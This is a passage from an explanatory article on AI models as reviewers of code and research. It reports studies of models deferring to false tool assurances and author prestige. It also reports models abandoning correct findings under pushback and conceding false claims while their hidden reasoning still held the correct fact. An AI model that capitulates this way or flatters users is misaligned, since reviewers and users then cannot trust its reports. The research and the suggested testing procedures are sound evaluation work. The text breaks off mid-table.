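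*Represented but misread* (2026) tested the same idea on models' judgments of texts, using prompts meant to shift the threshold. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers weren't almost all the same, the threshold moved reliably in all 14, while d' moved reliably in only three. This supports the volume-knob account for changes in general expectations, though the models were not reviewing code.

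The formula for d' assumes that suspicion varies as much among flawed pieces of work as among sound ones. If that isn't true, moving the threshold alone changes d'. In the invented case, moving the threshold could explain the whole drop from 1.09 to 1.04 if suspicion varied only about 7% less among the flawed functions than among the sound ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a corrected measure that uses confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and AUROC avoids the assumption. When the hit rate is 100% or the false alarm rate is zero, z is infinite, so testers usually add half a case to each count.

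The hit rate can also overstate how many flaws a reviewer has found. GPT-5.2 called nine flawed functions safe with the neutral prompt but vulnerable when told the security engineer had written them. It identified the real flaw in two and was partly right about two more. In the other five, it reported a problem that didn't exist.

### When the author's standing is useful information

If junior developers really do make more errors, a reviewer that knows the author is a junior can reasonably lower its threshold and flag code on weaker evidence. *Represented but misread* shows how large such a change should be. Raising the share of positive cases from 20% to 80% raises the odds that a text is positive, before anyone reads it, from 1:4 to 4:1. An ideal observer's odds of giving a positive answer should then become 16 times as high for every text, with no change in its ability to tell positive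 cases from negative ones.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that their models were using the context as a shortcut, because a closer look at sound code shouldn't produce more false alarms. The increase is good evidence that the models weren't simply looking more closely. But it doesn't prove a bias on its own, because a reviewer that correctly expected more errors would also raise more false alarms. The models also invented explanations that the code didn't support, which is stronger evidence of bias.

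Even a justified change in the threshold can mislead whoever reads the review. A manager who already trusts the senior engineer may take the AI's approval as independent support. If the AI approved the code partly because of the engineer's reputation, the manager has counted that reputation twice. It's usually better to have the reviewer judge only the code and let the manager decide how much weight to give the author's record.

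### Deference to the results of analysis tools

An earlier result from a tool can be much more specific than "SAFE", and the reviewer can often check it. For example, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, built a static analyser, which examines code without running it. It listed risky operations in C and C++ functions and noted which checks protected each one and which were missing. They gave these notes to models that had to decide whether a function was vulnerable.

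For two configurations of DeepSeek models, the full list of true notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points, which could be chance. Keeping only the notes about the operations involved in the fix raised it slightly more, but the gain was still not significant.

Liu and Gao then wrote false assurances that a vulnerable function had the check it lacked, and false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it had. The reviewer could disprove either kind of note by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the models' verdicts after these notes with the verdicts after true notes about the same operations.

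The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. In a later test of seven more models, false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not cause similar harm, and they helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions after a false alarm and 67% after true notes.

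The model's answers suggest why. It usually responded to a false alarm by looking at the operation, finding the check and rejecting the note, but it more often repeated a false assurance as fact without checking it. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate call to check each claim, it disproved 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognize a false assurance when asked to check. False assurances may still be harder to disprove, because the model has to make sure that no check exists rather than find one that does. It disproved all the false assurances about a function less often than all the false alarms.

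This result suggests that context does more than move the reviewer's threshold. If it only moved the threshold, a false alarm should have made the reviewer more willing to flag a repaired function. Across the seven additional models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe" on average, but false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". A reviewer seems to treat a specific claim it can check differently from a general sign that the code is good or bad.

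The size of the harm is less certain. The false assurances replaced true notes that had pointed to the missing check, so some of the drop may come from losing a useful warning. When Liu and Gao deleted all the assurances, false ones included, deepseek-chat caught no more vulnerable functions than before. The effect also varied between models and samples. Qwen-plus showed no drop in the first sample but lost 11 points in a later one.

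### Stated confidence and the prestige of an institution

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) found that a user's stated confidence or authority did almost no harm. They wrote ten descriptions of clinical research methods, each with one major flaw, and a corrected version of each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed all 20 five times under each combination of seven prompt framings and three levels of stated expertise.

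The models endorsed a flawed description as sound in only 3 of 2,100 reviews. The user's stated expertise had no measurable effect, and the framing had no significant effect overall. If anything, appeals to authority and expressions of confidence made the models recommend major revisions to sound descriptions slightly more often. Such unnecessary objections were the main problem in the study.

These errors were probably too easy for context to make much difference. The models almost never approved the flawed descriptions, whereas most of the models in the security tests could barely tell flawed code from sound code. The study also used only ten flaws, and a review that missed the planted flaw but objected to something else didn't count as a false endorsement. The study is good evidence that a confident user can't easily talk these models into approving an obvious mistake, but much weaker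 evidence about subtle mistakes.

Tests on scientific papers have found that prestige affects AI reviewers somewhat, though they measured overall judgments rather than missed errors. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), telling the reviewer that a paper came from a "world-leading lab" raised the paper's score by 0.25 points on average, and calling the source a "lesser-known institution" lowered scores by more.

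Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten published papers under 40 invented author names and four real universities. Papers from Harvard and Stanford got higher quality scores than the same papers from two less prestigious universities nearby. The model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when it was shown any author than when the author was hidden, a drop equal to about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Prestige had smaller effects on rejection, and these mostly disappeared after correction for multiple tests. The study tested only this one small model from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

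### Withholding context or telling the reviewer to ignore it

A user who worries about the effect of a name could leave it out or tell the reviewer to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared these two approaches in personal disputes and in decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They didn't test error-finding, but they could compare each answer directly with the same model's answer without the sensitive information.

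Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced some of the average bias but moved individual answers further from the blind answers, which the models gave without seeing that information. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by an average of 3.85 with no instruction and 9.24 when the researchers asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

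The models also tended to side with the user in a dispute, whichever side the user was on. Telling them not to be sycophantic hardly changed this in Qwen, but it made GPT-4.1 favour the other party.

Removing the information partway through the conversation didn't work well either. The researchers inserted a version of the case without race or gender and told the model to judge only that text. The answers were no longer significantly biased by race or gender, but they were still much further from the blind answers than with no instruction. They came much closer to the blind answers when the model received the verdict of a fresh copy that had never seen the information. The models followed that verdict in about 80% or more of the disputes, though somewhat more often when it favoured the user.

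In code review, instructions to ignore context have also given mixed results. Shahriar and colleagues told their models to base the verdict only on the code when the surrounding information was misleading. This helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the misleading information still had much of its effect on the open-weight models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse. Since people can also make context misleading on purpose, it's safer to leave out anything the reviewer doesn't need.

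Liu and Gao got a similar result with false assurances. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% in the first sample. In a new sample, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They had picked the best of four prompts on the same functions they used to measure the first gain, so that gain was probably overstated.

Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. The model compared each claim with the code, and the reviewer then received the notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test on new functions, when the notes contained false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%, and it did not lower the rate when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rate with false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, which was not significant. Earlier trials suggested that showing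 the reviewer the disproved claims helped more than removing them.

Leaving out names doesn't always hide the author. Without internet access, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues used, because the titles and authors were in its training data. It stopped recognizing the papers only after the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts. An AI reviewer could also recognize who wrote a famous paper or a well-known piece of software.

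### What the reviewer still needs to know

Withholding everything except the work would also remove the requirements. Without them, the reviewer can't recognize errors like the wrong divisor, and it may criticize choices the author made for good reasons.

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), a study of AI-written replacements for Python libraries, shows how much a specification can change a review. When reviewers saw only the changed code, they raised between 19 and 34 findings per module, many of them requests for behaviour outside the original scope. Acting on the findings reduced compatibility with the library by 5.5 percentage points. The developers then gave the reviewers a fixed specification and allowed only findings about code quality or a clause in that specification. This cut the findings to four or five and ended the loss of compatibility. The study didn't count missed errors, though,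 so some of the findings that disappeared may have been useful.

The evidence that requirements help a reviewer catch more errors is weaker than it first appears. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice*, asked eight older models to judge the quality of code changes. Adding the author's description raised the average F1 of the four commercial models from 36% to 62%, more than adding the surrounding code did. But accuracy rose only from 28% to 50%. The project had merged half of the changes in the sample, so a model that always gave the positive answer would also have an accuracy of 50%, with an F1 of 67%. The descriptions may therefore have changed which answer the models tended to give without making them good at the task.

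A description of the original problem did little to help the models find the faulty line. It raised the commercial models' rate of picking the right line first from 16.4% to 18.9% and made almost no difference to the open-weight models. Song's fresh sessions also did no better when they received the original request along with the work. Neither study tested errors that are visible only to someone who knows what the work should do, which are the clearest case for giving the reviewer the requirements.

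More material can also make reviews worse. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), models given more context were worse at finding problems that depended on the surrounding code. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that automatic searches often retrieved code unrelated to the problem, so the reviewer did little better than with no extra code. The paper suggests letting an agent look up what it needs instead.

Shahriar and colleagues propose one review that judges the security of the code without the author's description of the change, and another that uses the description to check whether the code does what the author intended. They haven't tested this, but it would keep the author's reassurances out of the security verdict without losing the explanation of the change.

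For most reviews, the prompt can state the requirements and leave out the author's name, the author's opinion of the work and any earlier overall verdict. For the averaging function, the prompt could be: "This function should return the mean of a list of scores. For 4, 6 and 8, the answer is 6. List any errors, and give an input that shows each one." If a tool has already produced specific findings, a separate session can check them against the code before the reviewer sees them.

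A team that wants to give the reviewer more context can test the effect on work with known errors. The team runs each piece twice, once with the usual description and once with only the requirements, and compares the misses and false alarms. If the description lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate while d' stays the same, it has made the reviewer more lenient. If d' rises, the description is probably helping the reviewer tell flawed work from sound work and is worth keeping.

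## Handling the author's reply to a criticism

An AI reviewer can report a real error and then drop it when the author disagrees. Suppose it tells a programmer that an averaging function divides by the wrong number, and the programmer replies, "No, the function is correct." If the reviewer apologizes and withdraws the finding, the error stays in the code, just as if the reviewer had missed it.

The tests with planted errors score the first review, so their miss rates leave out errors lost this way. To see how much difference this can make, take the reviewer from the first example, which flagged 60 of 100 flawed functions and 20 of 400 sound ones. The author disputes all 80 flags, and the reviewer withdraws a quarter of the correct ones and half of the false ones:

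| | First review | Withdrawn | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions flagged | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Sound functions flagged | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 40% | | 55% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | | 2.5% |
| Precision | 75% | | 82% |

The final miss rate is one minus the product of the share of errors found and the share of those findings kept, here 1 − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55. The reviewer was twice as likely to withdraw a false alarm as a correct finding, but it had made more correct findings, so 15 of its 25 withdrawals were mistakes. Precision rose, so someone who saw only the final list might think the discussion had improved the review.

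### Replies with evidence and replies with only confidence

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to AI review comments, includes replies with and without a claim the reviewer can check. The developer quoted in the title offered nothing to check. In another case, the AI warned about a possible input problem, and the developer answered that the code handled it four lines above. The reviewer can look there and should withdraw the warning if the code does handle it.

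Authors are often right to object. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, mainly because the suggestions didn't fit their coding practices or were invalid. A rejection doesn't prove that the reviewer was wrong, but a reviewer that never withdrew a criticism would keep many false alarms.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four small open models abandoned a correct answer when the user proposed a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" They also measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer after receiving a relevant reference note. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers, and Qwen3 8B abandoned 17.1%. When given the note, the four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers.

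Training a model to keep its answer when challenged can also make it ignore evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, the share of correct answers that Llama 3.1 abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points after such training, but the share of wrong answers that it corrected after seeing evidence also fell, by about 50 points. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that reducing sycophancy made models less responsive to context in general.

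An author's objection can be some evidence against a finding even when it comes with no argument. Suppose 75 of a reviewer's 100 findings are correct, and the author disputes 30% of the correct ones and 90% of the false ones. That gives about 23 disputed findings of each kind, so only half of the disputed findings are correct, compared with 75% of all findings. The objection is a good reason to check the code again, but it isn't enough to justify withdrawing the finding. If the author disputes everything, the objections don't help the reviewer distinguish correct findings from false ones.

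### The same argument in a conversation and side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how the form of a reply affects whether a model gives way. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then picked questions where another model had given a different answer and used that answer as the challenge. The first model was right in roughly half of the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

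The researchers presented each challenge as a user's reply in six ways. They also gave the model the question and both answers in a single new prompt and asked which answer was correct. The table shows the averages for the eight models.

| Form of the challenge | Challenge adopted | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
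| Reasoning with half the sentences removed | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Only the answer, in a formal request to assess it | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| A short remark on where the reasoning went wrong | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |

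More reasoning made the formal replies more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. But the most effective reply, "The answer should be C", gave no reasons. It contains the same information as the formal request with only an answer, yet the models adopted its answer more than three times as often. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to the casual, assertive tone, but the formal request also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, which may explain part of the gap.

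The quality of the arguments had some effect on whether the models changed their answers. In a sample of 319 replies with complete reasoning, a separate model scored the original argument and the challenge out of 25. On average, the challenge scored 0.89 points higher when the first model had changed its answer, and the original scored 2.58 points higher when it had not.

Seven of the eight models adopted the challenge more often in conversation than side by side. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which adopted it 86.0% of the time in conversation and 56.5% side by side. GPT-4.1's rates were 36.2% and 26.5%. The gaps for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o mini adopted the challenge less often in conversation (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%).

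With side-by-side judging, models abandoned correct answers less often than when they were given a reply with complete reasoning, by 14 percentage points, but they also corrected wrong answers less often, by 11 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a higher threshold for changing an answer. That can still suit a reviewer whose findings are mostly right. If the reviewer with 60 correct findings and 20 false alarms behaved like these models, it would have 33 correct findings and 7 false alarms left after a conversation, and 41 and 9 after side-by-side judging. However, multiple-choice questions are very different from code review, and the test used only questions on which models disagreed.

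### Challenges to a verdict

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) ran a test closer to a review, challenging models that had already judged someone else's work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose the better answer in 100 pairs. When asked neutrally to reconsider, the models changed none of their 200 verdicts. They changed 49% when the researchers argued for the rejected answer, and 74% when told that outside experts disagreed.

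For the pairs that people had also judged, the models reversed 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones. About two thirds of the original verdicts were correct, so 64% of the reversals changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. The models' stated confidence was always between 70 and 100, so it didn't help identify which verdicts would change.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the model's verdict, and only 19.4% of the verdicts changed. The models picked the answer the researchers argued for no more often than after a neutral request, which implies that they reversed about a fifth of their verdicts whether the challenge opposed or supported them. They seem to have changed their verdicts more because they were challenged than because the argument persuaded them.

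AI reviewers of scientific papers also give in to confident replies. In *When AI reviews science*, 81% of papers got a higher score after a confident reply without new evidence, and none got a lower one. Human reviewers seem to change their scores less often. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in which 75% to 81% of scores stayed the same after the authors replied and 17% to 23% rose. The comparison is rough because those replies varied in quality. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that replies backed by evidence were more likely to raise a score than vague defences, although the initial scores and the other reviewers' scores also strongly predicted the change.

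### Current models under repeated pressure

Research on this behaviour goes back at least to 2023, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They traced sycophancy partly to training on human feedback, and later researchers often reused their question "Are you sure?". Overly positive comments on a user's work are now called feedback sycophancy.

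Newer models still have this problem. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A model playing the user then kept insisting on the assumption, giving a new one-sentence argument each time. The table shows how often each model eventually stated the false assumption as fact.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
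|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions where the model didn't give the correct fact even in its first answer. Few authors would argue for 25 turns, so the first column is more relevant to a review. How often a model gives way also depends on how the user argues. When the objections came from a fixed script, DeepSeek gave way within five turns on 20% of the questions. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic.

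When the models gave in, their written reasoning often still contained the correct fact. This happened in 83% of the cases examined for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and in half of those for Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply left the correction out. A reviewer that withdraws a finding may therefore still be able to recognize the error in a session that doesn't include the argument.

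Asking a very small model to double-check each finding, which some users do as an easy way to remove false alarms, is likely to backfire. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters abandoned correct answers under pushback at 3.9 times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. The two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

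### Higher scores after a revision

If the author has changed the work, it may deserve a better review. In *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an AI system revised papers in response to AI reviews, and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the new versions. Papers written by people gained about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

The researchers then checked by hand whether the revisions had fixed the problems. In 22 pairs of original and revised papers, they looked at criticisms that appeared in reviews of the original but not of the revision. They set aside 56 that rewriting couldn't address, such as requests for new baselines. The revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174, or 47%. The remaining 93 had disappeared from the reviews even though the revisions hadn't addressed them.

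Some of those 93 criticisms would probably have disappeared from a second review of the unchanged paper, because reviews of the same work vary from run to run, as Song's experiment showed. Their disappearance therefore doesn't show that the reviewers were persuaded to drop them. The higher scores also have other possible explanations. The researchers had selected papers that all three models scored below 6, and papers picked for low scores tend to do better the second time even if nothing changes. Having a model polish 40% of a paper's text without changing the content also raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as the revisions did.

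A new score is weak evidence that the author has fixed anything. It's safer to check each old finding against the revised work.

### A procedure for disputed findings

The user should save the findings before the author replies, so that any finding the AI reviewer later drops is still on record. Each entry needs the location, the error and a way to check it. For the averaging function, the entry could name the divisor and give 4, 6 and 8 as a test input.

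If the author disputes a finding, a fresh session can compare the two arguments. Kim and Khashabi recommend this, although they didn't test it on review findings. The new session gets the requirements, the work, the criticism and the reply, without being told who wrote which argument. The user should keep every factual point in the reply but leave out rank and expressions of certainty, for the same reason as in the first review. Models that judge two texts can favour one because of its place in the order, so it's worth repeating the comparison with the order swapped.

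The session should withdraw a finding only if it can point to evidence in the work, such as a line of code, a passage or a test result. *DIAGPaper* (2026), a system for reviewing papers, has a similar rule. A model playing the author rates how valid each criticism is and how strongly the paper supports that rating, and the two sides argue for at most three rounds.

A reviewer should check the evidence in a reply, because it can be irrelevant or invented. The programmer might cite the formula for a sample variance, which has no bearing on a mean. Running the function on 4, 6 and 8 would show whether it returns the correct mean. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests models with replies that cite made-up papers with abstracts, so a reviewer should open a cited source before accepting it. If neither side's evidence settles the question, the finding should stay open until a person has looked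 at it.

A team can measure how well an AI reviewer handles replies by testing it on findings already known to be right or wrong. The team should count mistaken withdrawals as a share of the correct findings and justified withdrawals as a share of the false alarms, because a single withdrawal rate would hide the difference. If a program does the counting, someone should also read a few transcripts. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a script that searched each verdict for "CORRECT" and so also counted every "INCORRECT" as correct.

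The test replies should vary evidence and pressure separately, as *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) did in experiments on how models revise their judgments. For each false alarm, the team can write one reply that only insists, one that calmly points to the evidence, and one that does both. For each correct finding, it can write a neutral request to reconsider and a reply that only insists. A good reviewer withdraws the false alarms when it sees the evidence and keeps the correct findings under pressure. Guo and Cui also found that instructions to resist pressure sometimes moved a model's answers in the opposite direction, so the team should check that such an instruction doesn't stop the reviewer from withdrawing false alarms.

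## Adding a second model as reviewer

A fresh session can judge a dispute without the pressure of the conversation, but it can't correct something the model has wrongly learned. If the model has learned to calculate an average by dividing by one less than the number of scores, every fresh session will agree with a programmer who makes the same mistake. A different model may not make that mistake. Tan and colleagues found that the models they tested seldom shared self-consistent errors.

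That test used short questions, though, and other tests have found that models from different companies often make errors in the same places. A second reviewer helps only when it catches errors that the first one misses.

### How many errors two reviewers both miss

If two reviewers check the same work and the author acts on a flag from either one, an error goes unreported only if both reviewers miss it.

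If the first reviewer misses a share p1 of the errors, the second misses p2, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same p1 × p2 of the errors. Two reviewers that each miss 40% would then together miss 16%. But an error that is hard for one reviewer is usually hard for the other too, so the share that both miss tends to be higher.

To work out how much higher, give each reviewer a score of 1 for every error it misses and 0 for every error it catches. Multiplying the two scores gives 1 only when both reviewers miss the error, so the average of these products is the shared miss rate. By definition, the covariance of the scores is that average minus p1 × p2. The covariance also equals the correlation r times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore:

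shared miss rate = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

When both reviewers miss 40% of errors, this comes to 0.16 + 0.24r. The table shows the result for several second reviewers, each paired with a first reviewer that misses 40%.

| Second reviewer's miss rate | Correlation r | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 16.0% |
| 40% | 0.26 | 22.2% |
| 40% | 0.36 | 24.6% |
| 40% | 1 | 40.0% |
| 30% | 0.36 | 20.1% |
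| 60% | 0.26 | 30.2% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. These values come from a simpler task than review, so they only illustrate the size of the effect. At these values, switching to a different family lowers the shared miss rate by 2.4 percentage points. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second reviewer that misses 30% of errors instead of 40% lowers it by 4.5 points. A reviewer from another family that misses 60% is a worse choice than either.

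The errors that matter here are the ones the first reviewer missed, and a second reviewer also misses more of these than its overall miss rate suggests. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.36, the first misses 40 of every 100 errors, and the second misses 24.6 of those 40, or about 62%.

The shared miss rate, the fraction of errors that both reviewers miss, can't exceed the better reviewer's miss rate. If one reviewer misses 40% of errors and the other 60%, the shared miss rate is at most 40%, and the correlation between their misses is at most 0.67. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the maximum for this pair but not for two reviewers with equal miss rates, so the shared miss rate is easier to compare between pairs.

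### Song's experiment with outside models

Song also tested outside models as reviewers on the same 30 Korean pieces of work, containing 150 planted errors, that were used to compare fresh and same-session review. The experiment had ten conditions with 90 review sessions each. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work in four of them. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request.

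These are the average results for reviewers that saw only the work:

| Reviewer | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 72.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 34.2% |

None of the outside models differed significantly from Claude in F1, the measure that combines recall and precision. But two reviewers with similar scores can still find different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common:

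| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), and both missed the other 65 (43%). Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 54 (36%). The correlation between their misses was about 0.31. GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors that Claude had missed, but only 38% of those that Claude had found.

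The fairest comparison for the mixed pair is two fresh-session reviews by Claude, which together found 64 errors (42.7%). The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more, a significant difference (p = 0.006 after correction, 95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22 points). Across the combinations of runs Song tried, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%, so even the worst mixed pair did better than the best Claude pair.

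However, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two. The mixed pair may have done better mainly because it included a better reviewer. On the pieces where every session had worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference of about four percentage points that was not significant (p = 0.18). Using GPT-5.4 for both reviews might have worked about as well.

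Which reviewer did best also seemed to depend on the kind of work. On code, Claude had the highest F1, 40.7% against 37.2% for the best GPT-5.4 condition. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher than all four Claude conditions. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

Two models can also have little overlap because one of them finds few errors. On average, two fresh Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either one found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Flash found the fewest errors of any outside model, which limited how much it could overlap with Claude. The number of new errors a second model finds is a better guide to its value as a reviewer.

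Outside models also raised false alarms. About 9% of their findings that didn't match a planted error seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer said that a real feature or tool of the author's didn't exist. Song counted these by keyword, so the share is approximate.

The experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one, because one model wrote all the work and GPT-5.4 is both different from it and, apparently, more capable. The matching program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. It may also have undercounted the errors that Claude's English-language reviews found, which would exaggerate the mixed pair's lead. However, Claude planted the errors itself, so the test provides little evidence about errors that come from a mistaken belief, where a different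 model should help most.

Song then made the same comparison with published results from an older test, in which models from 2023 and 2024 had looked for errors in other answers. A second review by a different model found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than a second review by the same model, a difference that could be due to chance. Mixing the models raised the detection rate for answers by GPT-4 and lowered it for answers by Llama 2. The false alarm rate moved in the same direction each time, so part of the effect was probably a change in how readily the reviewers flagged answers.

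### Agreement between models on false claims

Gorbett and colleagues studied a simpler task than review. They had 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge whether the same fixed set of claims was true. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. The shared-miss formula applies here too, with p1 and p2 as the shares of false claims that each model accepts.

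The researchers read each model's verdict from its yes-or-no answer and also with probes of its internal activity. They compared families using two types of probe, so the correlations don't describe written answers:

| | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
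| Logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but almost the same amount of false agreement. This is partly because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The other half is p1 × p2, which depends only on how accurate the models are. Two of the five families also had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs. They were less accurate than average, which raised the false agreement of mixed pairs. Without them, mixed pairs had slightly less false agreement than same-family pairs with one probe and the same amount with the other.

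False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models than between families, ranging from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. The developer is therefore a poor basis for choosing which two models to combine.

Accuracy made more difference. When the researchers adjusted the yes-or-no answers to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better almost entirely because each reader made fewer errors. The part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

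In written answers, too, models' errors are only slightly more correlated within a family than between families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of 15 models were correlated on questions with known answers. On a mix of fairly easy question sets, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 between families.

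### The consistency floor

Measuring false agreement normally takes an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without one, by asking models separately about opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one of these is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same error, whichever claim is false.

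The consistency floor is the share of claim pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%, while the real rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so without an answer key they look the same as correct answers.

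After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes too often, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the models and the questions. It tends to reveal least about models that rarely contradict themselves, which are also the ones people would most like to use.

One could adapt this check to code review, although Gorbett and colleagues didn't test that. In separate sessions, each reviewer could judge the claims "This function returns the mean for every non-empty list" and "There is a non-empty list for which this function doesn't return the mean". If both reviewers accept both claims, their approvals are weak evidence that the function is correct. But if the function divides by one less than the count and both reviewers have wrongly learned that this is right, they will accept the first claim, reject the second and pass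 the check. The two claims must also be true opposites, because accepting both proves nothing if both could be true.

### Reviewing work that a model wrote

The models in the study judged fixed claims that none of them had written, so the false claims did not come from the models' own mistakes. A model's own work contains the errors it failed to avoid, and a reviewer with similar training is more likely to overlook those errors. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated in that setting. Their models also gave a one-word verdict on a claim that had already been picked out, while a reviewer has to search a long piece of work for the claim that is wrong.

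*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested models on real mistakes by coding agents. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had each tried to add features to open-source projects. The study took 109 faulty attempts by each model and paired each one with a correct attempt by the same model at the same task. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 attempts. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, but they didn't know which model had written each attempt.

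The three GPT models treated their own code very differently from everyone else's:

| | Their own code | Other models' code |
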